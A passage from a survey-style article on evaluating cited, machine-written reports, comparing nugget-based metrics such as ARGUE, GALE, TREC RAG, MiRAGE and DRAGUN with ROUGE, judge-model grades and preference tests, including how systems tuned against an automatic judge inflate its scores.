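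It is extreme to assume that a system can predict every nugget, but systems already predict some of them. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible generated a question about how much the court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and an assessor had written the same question. Crucible can also cover a nugget by accident. Its question about how many cases Bayer had lost led to a sentence that also included what the lawsuits alleged, which was another of the assessors' nuggets. Having people write the nuggets therefore doesn't prevent systems from predicting them, because a strong model and a careful assessor will often come up with the same questions.

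The researchers do not believe the scores of 0.99 reflect real quality, but they had little human evidence either way. They compared two reports on one request, the plain version and one that used both kinds of leaked knowledge, and could not agree on which had more relevant facts. One researcher found the citations in the second version more trustworthy.

RAGTIME's human scores allow a better test of the citation filter. Dietz and colleagues report that filtering raised Crucible's citation support on RAGTIME from 0.83 to 0.99 according to Auto-ARGUE. Nine runs with names starting with "cru" have both human and Auto-ARGUE scores. Auto-ARGUE scores their sentence support between 0.83 and 0.96, and the assessors score it between 0.49 and 0.64. Auto-ARGUE's scores are 0.37 higher on average, but the gap is more than 0.4 for several other runs, including NC State's. The assessors still gave four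 of the nine the top four places for support. So the filter, or something else about the system, seems to produce better citations, and most of the inflation applies to other systems too.

The filter did more damage to comparisons between Crucible's own variants, because a judge's scores no longer separate a system's good versions from its poor ones once the system has consulted that judge. With Auto-ARGUE as the judge, the filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. When people judged citations from Crucible variants in another TREC track, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

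The effect on rankings can be larger. Dietz and colleagues cite an experiment with UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is. Its ranking of 60 systems agreed with people's ranking with a tau of 0.89. When Clarke and Dietz changed the systems to reorder their documents by UMBRELA's grades, the tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. People judged the changed systems to be better than before, so a change that improved the systems also made UMBRELA less reliable for ranking them.

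### Defences

Dietz and colleagues propose keeping nuggets hidden, judging with several prompts, and using a judge model that the systems' developers do not have. They also suggest adding a filter like Crucible's to existing systems to test whether an evaluation can be fooled before anyone relies on it. DoGMaTiQ recommends writing nuggets with a different family of models from the ones that wrote the reports. This works only while evaluators know which models the systems use, and it fails if everyone comes to prefer the same model.

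Mayfield and colleagues want nuggets that researchers can reuse, which conflicts with keeping them secret because reuse normally means publishing them. A published list can end up in a model's training data or in a developer's tests. As a compromise, Dietz and colleagues favor letting researchers submit systems to a platform that holds the nuggets and returns only scores.

Dietz and Yang add that benchmark organizers should keep people involved and should not treat a single generated nugget list as the truth. They entered both halves of the Rag4Reports challenge, using PrefNugget's questions both to judge reports and to write them, but they say in a footnote that evaluation systems must involve human assessors to be reliable.

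Their reports also show that copying from the sources is an easy way to get a high score. Crucible had a sentence support of 0.965 when it copied passages word for word, and 0.684 when it condensed the same kind of passages into its own sentences. The copied passages also covered slightly more nuggets, because they contained extra facts that nobody had asked the system to find.

### The Auto-Judge benchmark

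If judges can fail in these ways, they need testing as much as the systems do. Farzi and colleagues built Auto-Judge to test them. The pilot data contain about 16,000 cited reports and answers from three TREC 2025 tracks: RAGTIME, RAG, and DRAGUN, whose systems write background reports that help readers assess a news article. Researchers submit a judge, and the benchmark compares its rankings with the tracks' official ones.

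Several features are meant to limit circularity. The data do not name the teams or runs. The organizers hold back the official scores and return only the results of the comparison, so a judge's developers cannot tune it to the answers. Because developers submit the judge as a program, the organizers can rerun it on new requests or with newer models. They can also plant deceptive passages in the documents to test whether they mislead the judge.

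Farzi and colleagues tried a few simple judges first. One uses no language model and combines word matching with a preference for a moderate length. The others have a model rate the whole response from 0 to 3. A last one adds Auto-ARGUE's citation check. The table gives their Kendall's tau with the official rankings:

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG, vital nuggets | RAGTIME, nugget coverage | RAGTIME, F1 |
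|---|---|---|---|---|
| no language model | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.251 |
| rating by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 | 0.539 |
| rating by Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 | 0.473 |
| Qwen rating plus Llama citation check | not run | not run | not run | 0.579 |

No judge did best everywhere. On DRAGUN, word matching beat both models, which Farzi and colleagues attribute to the track's different task. A good result on one track is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on another. Adding the citation check to Qwen's rating improved its agreement on F1, as expected since half of that score is about citations, but adding it to Llama's rating did not (0.532 against 0.539). Agreement was again lower when the measure gave more weight to the top of the ranking, with a best value of 0.376 for RAGTIME's F1.

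The RAGTIME columns have the same weakness as PrefNugget's results, because Auto-ARGUE used a Llama model to produce the official scores. Farzi and colleagues think this explains why Llama did better than Qwen on RAGTIME, while Qwen did better on the other two tracks. This circularity between two judges would reward a new judge for repeating Auto-ARGUE's mistakes.

These programs are also sensitive to details of their setup. Farzi and colleagues took Auto-ARGUE's prompt for checking citations, ran it on Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3, and combined the answers slightly differently. Their ranking had a tau of 0.465 with the ranking by Auto-ARGUE's sentence support, lower than Auto-ARGUE's agreement with RAGTIME's assessors.

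## Other evaluations that separate coverage from support

ARGUE credits a fact only if the report cites a document that supports it. Most other evaluations with separate scores for coverage and support credit any fact that appears in the text, with or without a supporting citation, and score the citations on their own. They also differ in what they count and in whether they merge the scores.

### GALE's nugs

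DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, separated coverage from support well before language models wrote reports, in its GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) program. The program's systems, called distillers, searched text and audio in English, Chinese and Arabic and answered queries in English. The queries followed seventeen templates, such as one asking for attacks in a given place. *Evaluation of Document Citations in Phase 2 GALE Distillation* (Babko-Malaya, Hunter and colleagues) describes a round in which the organizers compared the systems with bilingual people who answered the same queries using ordinary tools.

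Annotators marked the nuggets in each answer. In a sentence about a UN policeman killed late Sunday on a motorway north of Pristina, they marked the killing, the time and the place as three nuggets. They then grouped the nuggets from all the answers, human and machine, into "nugs". Two nuggets share a nug if they mean the same thing or if one is just more specific, as with "August of 1991" and "August 27, 1991".

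Each nug has a relevance R between 0 and 1. A nugget's degree of membership D is 1 if it is the most precise in its nug and lower if it is vaguer. The organizers' definitions of right and missing information reduce to this formula:

recall = sum of R × D over all nugs ÷ sum of R over all nugs

Suppose a query has three nugs with relevance 1, 1 and 0.5. A system that gives the first exactly, gives the second with a membership of 0.8 and misses the third has a recall of 1.8/2.5 = 0.72. Because the nugs came from the pooled answers, this recall, like RAGTIME's, cannot count a fact as missing if nobody found it.

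GALE's precision measured relevance instead of support. Irrelevant and repeated nuggets reduced it, so an accurate, well-cited fact that nobody had asked for lowered a GALE system's score, whereas in ARGUE it is neutral. GALE's annotators marked nuggets only in relevant text, and the organizers estimated how many wrong nuggets the rest contained.

GALE scored citations separately, with their own recall, precision and F-value. A system had to indicate which part of its text, or "chunk", each citation supported, so two articles could each support half of a sentence without either citation failing, unlike in RAGTIME. Annotators graded how much of each nugget the chunk contained and how far the document supported it. Citation recall also depended on the documents that other distillers had correctly cited for the same nug, because the evaluation was meant to reward alternative sources and corroboration.

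The final score merged the two sides by weighting each nug's contribution to recall by the square root of its citation F-value:

citation-weighted recall = average over all nugs of (D × √citation F-value)

Here D is the average membership of the system's nuggets in the nug. A fact with no correct citation therefore earns ordinary recall but no citation-weighted recall. Suppose a system cites one sound article for a fact and other systems have found three more. The system's citation precision for that fact is 1, its citation recall is 0.25 and its F-value is 0.4, so the fact counts for √0.4 = 0.63. In ARGUE, one sound citation earns full credit.

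Checking citations also kept errors out of the answer key. A machine translation might turn 300 people visiting a town into people visiting 300 towns. Without a check, that error would have entered the answer key as a fact, and other systems would have been marked as missing it. The annotators also had to open the source to judge the relevance of about 30% of the snippets.

On newswire, the machines' F-value for information averaged 0.51 times the human value, and weighting by citations raised this ratio to 0.54. The weighting helped the machines on three of the four types of source, partly because the human distillers provided only the document behind each response, while the machines had to list alternatives. On blogs and newsgroups, the machines' citation recall was 1.41 times the human figure.

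### AutoNuggetizer and the TREC RAG track

TREC's RAG track is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents that a search has found. In 2024, its systems answered 301 queries from Bing's search logs in at most 400 words, citing passages from a collection of 113 million. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe AutoNuggetizer, the program that scored the content of the answers:

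1. NIST's assessors, or the relevance grader UMBRELA, pick out the documents that are at least "related" to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads these documents and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each a statement of 1 to 12 words.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay. The program sorts them by importance and keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o reads an answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

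The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives nothing for a partial match:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully in the answer ÷ vital nuggets on the list

Pradeep and colleagues show five of the nuggets for a query about African rulers' role in the triangular trade, along with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer. The answer fully contains two of the four vital nuggets, that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It partly contains a third, that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and omits the fourth, that they waged wars to capture more slaves. Strict vital recall on these five nuggets alone would be 2/4 = 0.5. The fifth nugget is labeled okay, so it does not count toward this score.

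This score does not consider citations. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), an earlier account of the results, acknowledges that the score ignores hallucinations. An invented claim takes up space in an answer but does not otherwise hurt its score, and a fact from the model's training earns the same credit as one with a source.

### How well AutoNuggetizer agrees with assessors

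NIST's assessors tested the program on 45 runs in two ways. For 36 queries, they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per query. For another 20, they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours each. In both cases, they matched nuggets to answers by hand.

The fully automatic ranking of runs by strict vital recall had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets and 0.727 with the ranking from handwritten ones. Part of the gap comes from the smaller number of queries in the handwritten condition, since tau fell to 0.826 on a 20-query subset of the edited condition. The rest may come from assessors staying close to the draft they were editing. If so, 0.887 overstates how well the program reproduces independent human judgment.

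Agreement on single queries was much weaker. The average tau within a query was 0.490 when the whole process was automatic, and 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching. This supports keeping people in charge of the nugget list and giving the matching to a model, as Auto-ARGUE does.

GPT-4o was also somewhat stricter than the assessors. It found 27.2% of the edited nuggets fully present in the answers, while the assessors found 35.6%. It used the "partial" label almost three times as often as they did.

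### Support in the 2024 RAG track

The track scored citations separately, sentence by sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe two measures, in which full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0:

weighted precision = total support ÷ sentences with a citation

weighted recall = total support ÷ all sentences

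Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. Its weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Weighted recall does not use nuggets. It is close to RAGTIME's sentence support, but it gives half credit for partial support and does not exempt introductions.

An answer could have up to 20 citations per sentence, too many for the assessors to read, so they judged only the first. Thakur and colleagues intend weighted precision to penalize overcitation, but a bad second or third citation therefore has no effect on the score. Weighted recall falls when sentences lack citations. One of the organizers' GPT-4o baselines scored 0.654 on precision and 0.401 on recall, which suggests that about four in ten of its sentences had no citation.

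The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on about 11,000 sentence-passage pairs. When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o, out of three, 56% of the time. When they could see GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%, though some of that increase may be deference to the model. The rankings of runs based on GPT-4o's labels and on the assessors' labels had a tau above 0.79.

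In 2024, GPT-4o judged citation support more leniently than human assessors did. It found no support in 18% of the pairs that assessors judged from scratch, while the assessors found none in 35%. Because the model was harsher than people on coverage that year, a merged score would have mixed errors in opposite directions.

Thakur and colleagues also had another person judge 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. This judge sided with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs from the from-scratch condition and with the assessor on 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage or apparently relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it confused police with security specialists. The judge's decisions are evidence against treating NIST's labels as the truth, but they come from only one person.

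### What changed in 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from short queries to "narratives" of two or three sentences, which a model wrote from groups of related queries. One narrative is about the effects of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about changes in equipment, training and mindset.

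Two GPT-4.1 models divided each narrative into draft sub-narratives, such as "athlete compensation issues", and people checked the drafts. Assessors or a model linked each nugget to a sub-narrative. An answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully contains at least one nugget linked to it, so this score is more lenient than strict vital recall. It measures how many parts of the request an answer addresses, and an answer with one fact about each part would score 1.0.

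Several models now drafted the nuggets together, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge of support. The track still scored support by sentence, checking only each sentence's first citation, and did not combine the support score with recall. The table gives human scores for six runs, with content scored on 22 narratives and support on 17.

| Run | Strict vital recall | Sub-narratives covered | Support (weighted recall) |
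|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third (RMIT) | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent (NC State) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined (WING-II) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Of the 20 runs that assessors scored by hand for content, the one with the best support had the lowest recall. Its name suggests that it built its answers without a language model, probably by copying from passages. Because recall gave credit without citations, the uema2lab run had the ninth-highest recall even though its first citations supported almost nothing. It would have lost most of that recall under ARGUE's rule.

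The automatic judges gave higher scores than the human assessors. When GPT-4.1 replaced people in matching the same edited nuggets to the answers, strict vital recall rose for all 20 runs, and RMIT's went from 0.39 to 0.48. The 2024 result was the opposite, so whether a model judge is strict or lenient seems to depend on the model and the task. RMIT's support score was also higher with GPT-OSS as the judge, at 0.50 instead of 0.36. Upadhyay and colleagues still consider GPT-OSS a reliable substitute for people when ranking runs on support.

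### MiRAGE's claims

MiRAGE, which also covers reports based on video and audio, measures coverage and support in the same unit, the subclaim. For coverage, the evaluator needs a reference list of subclaims that the report should contain. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* defines four scores:

- **InfoP**: the share of the report's claims that the topic's documents support
- **InfoR**: the share of the reference claims that the report contains
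- **CiteP**: the share of the report's claims that their cited documents support
- **CiteR**: the share of the reference claims that the report gives in a sentence citing a document that contains the claim

InfoF1 is the harmonic mean of InfoP and InfoR, and CiteF1 is the harmonic mean of CiteP and CiteR. No single score combines InfoF1 and CiteF1. Suppose a report correctly dates *Endgame*'s record to July 2019 but cites an article about the Chinese re-release of *Avatar*. The claim counts towards InfoP and InfoR but not towards CiteP or CiteR.

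CiteR is the closest of the four to ARGUE's nugget recall. It is more lenient than RAGTIME's version, because two facts in one sentence can each earn credit from a different article. MiRAGE cannot reward a report for saying that information is missing.

The researchers ranked RAGTIME's runs with several automatic metrics and compared the rankings with those of the human assessors. ROUGE-L and BERTScore are older metrics that measure how similar a text is to a reference, the first by its words and the second by its meaning. The table gives Kendall's tau:

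| Metric | Coverage | Citation support |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGE | 0.777 | 0.792 |
| Auto-ARGUE | 0.549 | 0.663 |
| BERTScore | 0.298 | -0.115 |
| ROUGE-L | -0.166 | 0.459 |

MiRAGE's lead over Auto-ARGUE is large, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* attributes it to judging claims instead of sentences. But the judge model may explain part of the lead. MiRAGE ran on Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, while the two Auto-ARGUE figures are identical to those that Lawrie and colleagues obtained with a Llama 3 judge. A fair comparison of claims and sentences would use the same judge model for both metrics.

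The comparison with ALCE, the citation benchmark of Gao and colleagues, and with another text metric, RAGAs, is on WikiVideo, where systems write articles from videos. People rated each article's overall quality from 1 to 5 and separately checked whether the videos supported its claims. The table gives each metric's tau with these two judgments:

| Metric | Overall quality | Support in the videos |
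|---|---|---|
| MiRAGE, InfoR | 0.666 | -0.133 |
| MiRAGE, InfoP (checked against the videos) | 0.208 | 0.733 |
| MiRAGE, CiteR | 0.429 | -0.067 |
| MiRAGE, CiteP (checked against the videos) | -0.104 | 0.267 |
| ARGUE, nugget coverage | -0.001 | -0.133 |
| ARGUE, sentence support | -0.050 | -0.033 |
| ALCE, claim recall | 0.116 | -0.052 |
| ALCE, citation quality | -0.006 | -0.085 |
| RAGAs, faithfulness | 0.182 | 0.030 |
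| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.000 |

No metric did well at tracking both people's sense of quality and whether the videos supported the text. InfoR tracked only the first, and InfoP only the second. The raters' own judgments of the two also diverged, with an average tau of only 0.119 between human checks of support and the quality ratings. This is good evidence for keeping coverage and support separate, because a reader's overall impression seems to be a poor guide to whether the sources back the text.

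The results are weaker evidence that MiRAGE is the best metric for video. BERTScore did slightly better on quality, and the WikiVideo test covered only three versions of one system on ten topics. On a second set of video articles, InfoR correlated negatively with the quality ratings (tau = -0.199). Automatic checking is also less reliable on video. The best model that could handle combined sound and pictures judged 70% of such claims correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

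### DRAGUN and BioGen

DRAGUN, the TREC 2025 track on assessing news articles, limited reports to 250 words. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how assessors wrote the track's scoring lists, or rubrics. Three assessors researched each of the 30 articles on the open web, and one of them merged their work into at most ten questions with short answers. Each question is worth 4, 2 or 1 points, depending on how much the reader needs the answer.

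The unit of recall is the single answer. A report earns 1 for giving it fully, 0.5 for giving it partly and 0 otherwise:

score = sum over questions of (points × average credit for the question's answers) ÷ total points

One 4-point question, about what *The Verge* is, has three answers: a technology news site owned by Vox Media, a left-center outlet with high factual reporting, and an outlet with no failed fact checks in five years. A report that gives only the first answer earns 4/3 = 1.33 points. Auto-ARGUE does not give this kind of partial credit for nuggets.

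DRAGUN required its systems to cite the collection but did not score the citations. Zhang and colleagues leave citation scoring to future work. They do report a contradiction score, which uses the same formula but counts answers that the report contradicts. This score is a weak replacement for precision because it can reflect a false claim only if the claim conflicts with something on the list. Only 0.8% of the assessors' verdicts were contradictions, too few to separate the systems.

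The assessors used the open web, so the list could include facts that no system had found, unlike in RAGTIME. But the collection may not contain some of the answers, so a perfect score may be impossible.

An automatic judge built on GPT-OSS 120B ranked 26 DRAGUN runs with a tau of 0.872 against the assessors' ranking. It matched 86.7% of the assessors' labels, but 86.4% of those labels were "none", so a judge that always answered "none" would do about as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.50.

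By contrast, BioGen, a TREC track on biomedical questions, focuses mainly on whether systems can attribute the statements in an answer to published research.

### Deep-research benchmarks

Benchmarks for systems that search at length and write long reports often separate coverage from support too. DeepScholar-Bench scores how many essential facts a research summary contains and checks its citations separately. RAVine scores coverage and citations separately for each block of a report.

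### The designs compared

| Evaluation | Unit of recall | Unit of precision or support | Do uncited facts earn recall? | Are the scores merged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUE, as in RAGTIME | nugget question | sentence | no | yes, as F1 beside the separate scores |
| GALE | nug, weighted by relevance | nugget for relevance; nugget and cited document for support | yes, but not in citation-weighted recall | yes, as a citation-weighted F-value |
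| TREC RAG 2024 | vital nugget | sentence, with its first citation | yes | no |
| TREC RAG 2025 | vital nugget; sub-narrative | sentence, with its first citation | yes | no |
| MiRAGE | reference claim | claim in the report | yes in InfoR, no in CiteR | into two F1 scores, not one |
| DRAGUN | rubric answer, weighted by importance | none; contradictions of rubric answers | yes | no |
| DeepScholar-Bench | nugget | sentence, with nearby citations | yes | no |
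| RAVine | nuggets, by block | block, against expected pages | yes | no |

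## Comparison with scores for the whole document

ARGUE and related methods divide a report into parts and score each one. The alternative is a single score for the whole text. Researchers usually get this score by measuring how much the report overlaps with a reference text, having a judge model grade it against general criteria, or asking a person or model which of two reports is better.

### Overlap with a reference text

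The best-known overlap score is ROUGE, which comes from the DUC summarization evaluations. Mayfield and colleagues recount how Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy first tried a measure from machine translation on DUC's summaries. They found that simply counting the words a summary shared with a human one agreed better with the assessors. ROUGE has several versions, which in their recall form are:

- ROUGE-1: the share of the reference's words that also appear in the report
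- ROUGE-2: the share of the reference's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in the report
- ROUGE-L: the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, as a share of the reference's length

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. A language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and two words with similar meanings get similar lists. The score then has two halves:

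precision = average, over the report's words, of each word's similarity to its closest match in the reference

recall = average, over the reference's words, of each word's similarity to its closest match in the report

BERTScore F1 is the harmonic mean of BERTScore precision and recall, which, unlike sentence precision and nugget recall, do not involve citations or nuggets. *BERTScore* (2019) presents the metric as simple and usable for any task but finds no clearly best configuration, and the score depends on which language model computes the similarities.

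Mayfield and colleagues object to using ROUGE for reports because it needs expensive reference reports, handles invented content poorly, and doesn't account for citations. A sentence from their model report on the two films illustrates the problem with invented content: "Avengers: Endgame replaced Avatar as the highest grossing film in 2019". The table shows how two other sentences score against it.

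| Sentence in the report | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Do the sources support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, with 2018 instead of 2019 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/11 = 0.91 | no |
| "In 2019 Endgame overtook Avatar to become the top-earning movie ever" | 5/11 = 0.45 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 3/11 = 0.27 | yes |

The false sentence scores at least twice as high as the true one on every version of ROUGE. BERTScore would give the paraphrase a fairer score, but it would probably penalize the wrong year even less than ROUGE does, because language models represent neighboring years similarly.

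That wrong year lowers ROUGE even less in a full report. The model report has about 70 words, so a copy with only that error would have a ROUGE-1 of 0.99. Under ARGUE, the copy would lose credit for one of its five sentences and one of its five nuggets, so precision and recall would both be 0.8. If the copy also had no citations, its ROUGE-1 would stay at 0.99, but both ARGUE scores would fall to zero.

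References are costly to write, and their quality matters too, since scores in DUC depended heavily on which analyst had written the reference. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* found that BERTScore's agreement with people's ratings of video articles fell from a tau of 0.69 on one dataset to 0.10 on another, and attributes such failures to less comprehensive references. Mayfield and colleagues see a minor use for ROUGE. If an assessor writes a model report while preparing nuggets, they can also compute ROUGE against it for comparison.

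### Grades from a judge model

A judge model can grade a report without a reference text. It receives the request, the report and some criteria, and returns a number. In the simplest form, the judge answers a single question per report, as in the Auto-Judge baselines that use ratings from 0 to 3.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more detailed version of whole-document scoring. Experts adapted its 50 report-writing tasks from questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The judge scores each report from 1 to 10 on 101 items, which are the same for every task. A program combines these scores into five dimensions: request fulfillment, analytical soundness, structural coherence, format and style, and ethics. A separate module checks the report's claims against its sources, adding two more dimensions.

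### Preference between two reports

In a preference test, someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Search Arena, a public website, collects such votes from users who ask a question and get answers from two models with web search. Users can also vote that the answers are equally good or equally bad.

A judge model can vote instead. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the question and the two answers in random order. They prompted it to consider correctness, helpfulness, completeness, accuracy, depth and detail, to ignore length, and to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. They did not give it the sources, so it could judge whether a citation looked plausible but not whether it supported the sentence.

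Preferences show which answer is better but not how good either one is. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems, so arenas compare only some pairs and estimate the ranking from those. Comparing every pair of RAGTIME's 47 multilingual runs, for example, would take 1,081 comparisons for each request.

### What the two measures leave out

The order of the sentences is not the only thing that sentence support and nugget coverage miss.

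A report can contradict itself without losing points. Suppose two articles on an earthquake give death tolls of 40 and 55. If a report gives 40 in its third sentence and 55 in its tenth, with the right citation each time, both sentences count as supported. If the assessor accepts either figure, the report also gets credit for the death-toll nugget.

Repetition can even raise the sentence support score, because each supported sentence counts as another success even if it repeats a nugget. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores redundancy separately by having a judge model compare pairs of paragraphs. The judge compares at most 30 pairs per report, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the report's length. A report with 20 paragraphs has 190 pairs.

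Emphasis doesn't affect the score either. A report gets the same credit for a vital fact in its opening line as in a subordinate clause near the end.

ARGUE's largest omission is analysis. Suppose the Hollywood reporter had asked which studio's re-release was the better business decision. A good answer would weigh the costs against the ticket sales and reach a judgment that no article contains. ARGUE cannot reward that judgment, and an assessor following the decision tree would penalize it as an uncited claim unless it passed as a summary of earlier sentences.

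### Does the reason for leaving them out still hold?

Mayfield and colleagues left out coherence and structure because systems in 2024 did not seem to struggle with them. They also left out original analysis because there is no document to cite for it.

The first reason still holds for fluency, since format and style was among the best dimensions for every system in Han and colleagues' tests. It holds less well for structure. The table compares two versions of each of three models: one that reasoned about the task and then wrote from memory, and one that ran as a deep research agent. Information integrity mainly measures whether sources support the claims.

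| Model | Setup | Request fulfillment | Analytical soundness | Structural coherence | Format and style | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | from memory | 5.08 | 5.70 | 6.89 | 7.92 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | deep research | 4.51 | 5.31 | 5.89 | 7.17 | 5.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | from memory | 4.96 | 5.74 | 7.11 | 8.11 | 2.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | deep research | 4.66 | 5.56 | 6.53 | 7.41 | 5.90 |
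| Qwen3-235B | from memory | 5.03 | 5.32 | 6.65 | 7.92 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | deep research | 4.22 | 4.80 | 5.12 | 7.05 | 6.44 |

All three models wrote worse-organized reports when they did research. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can leave the problem less clearly defined and the argument less clearly structured. If so, this weakness affects the kind of system that ARGUE is for, and it probably matters more in a report of several thousand words than in the 300-word reports of RAGTIME's short task. The evidence is limited because a judge model assigned the grades, a 6 out of 10 has no fixed meaning, and newer models have replaced these three.

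The same figures also show a problem with relying on grades alone. Every model did better on the first four dimensions without sources than with them, so a judge that graded only those dimensions would prefer the report without sources, which a reader can't check.

The second reason is sound, but it limits where ARGUE applies. This limit matters more now that people ask for recommendations and comparisons as well as facts. Request fulfillment and analytical soundness were among the weakest dimensions for the deep research systems. Within request fulfillment, reports did especially badly at stating what they covered, what they left out and what they assumed. A nugget list will not reveal that problem unless an assessor writes a nugget for it.

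### Nugget scores and users' preferences

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested how often nugget scores agree with users' votes in Search Arena. They used 5,103 comparisons in which the user asked a single question. For each comparison, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of about 12.5 nuggets from the answers and the web pages behind them, then decided which nuggets each answer contained. The answer with the higher nugget score won, unless the scores differed by 0.07 or less, which counted as a tie.

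Users picked a winner in 3,475 battles. The table shows how the nugget scores and the GPT-4.1 preference judge did on those battles:

| Outcome | Nugget scores | GPT-4.1 comparing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| same winner as the user | 1,862 (54%) | 2,298 (66%) |
| opposite winner | 817 (24%) | 1,102 (32%) |
| tie | 796 (23%) | about 75 (2%) |

The preference judge agreed with users more often than the nugget scores did, but mostly because it almost never called a tie. When each method picked a winner, the nugget scores matched the user's choice 70% of the time, and the judge matched it 68% of the time. The two methods therefore predict users' preferences about equally well in those cases, but the nugget method calls a tie more often when the answers are close.

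Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call it remarkable that a count of facts alone predicts more than half of users' choices, since formatting, fluency and the presentation of citations may also affect votes. Random guessing among three outcomes would predict only a third of the choices, but the count still fails to predict nearly half.

Some disagreements come from vague questions. When one user typed only "Potatoes", one answer covered history and nutrition, and the other covered cooking methods and varieties. The user preferred the cooking answer, but the nugget scores were higher for the other. The nugget scores gave the opposite winner in 19% of battles with ambiguous questions and 15% of those with knowledge-intensive ones, though with only 196 ambiguous questions, that difference could be chance. Agreement was highest on knowledge-intensive questions, at 56% to 59%. Those are the closest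 to report requests, and ARGUE-style requests also describe the reader, which removes much of the ambiguity.

The study has a weakness as a test of ARGUE. Agreement with users barely changed when GPT-4.1 wrote the nuggets from the two answers without any web pages. An invented fact in one answer could then become a nugget and earn that answer credit. The study's nuggets therefore measure how much relevant content an answer has, whereas ARGUE's also require a document that supports the fact. Users' votes also can't show which method is better at detecting unsupported claims, because users didn't have to open the sources.

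Experts often disagree about which of two long research reports is better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of machine-written reports. Two experts who read the same pair agreed 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random choices if they had to pick one. A judge model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With only 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, so the judge's apparent advantage over the experts may not be real.

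### Grades and experts' ratings

Han and colleagues tested which parts of a grading prompt bring a judge model's grades closer to those of experts. Two subject experts rated each of 45 reports, and five judge models graded the same reports with four versions of the prompt, each adding to the previous one. The table gives averages over the five judges. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings by how far each item moves between them, and 1 means they are identical. Pairwise agreement is how often the judge and an expert put two reports in the same order. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the five judges agree with one another.

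| Grading prompt | Spearman with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Alpha between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| one overall grade | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| with quality dimensions | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| with the 101 detailed items | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| with expert guidance for each task | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| the two experts with each other | 0.74 | 0.79 | |

Breaking the grade into more items did little on its own, and made the judges less consistent with one another than a single overall grade did. The large gain came from the expert guidance, which is very close to a nugget list. It lists what an adequate report on that task should contain, as statements the judge can check against the report. The result suggests that general criteria are not enough for expert topics, and that someone who knows the subject still has to write down what the report needs.

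Nugget lists also have a weakness, which Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured in *DRBench Pro*. They built each task from a tree of linked Wikipedia articles. The main branches are the directions a report could explore, and each link becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the report covers that relationship. Each task has about 306 questions. The simplest score is the share of questions answered yes, which works like nugget recall without citations.

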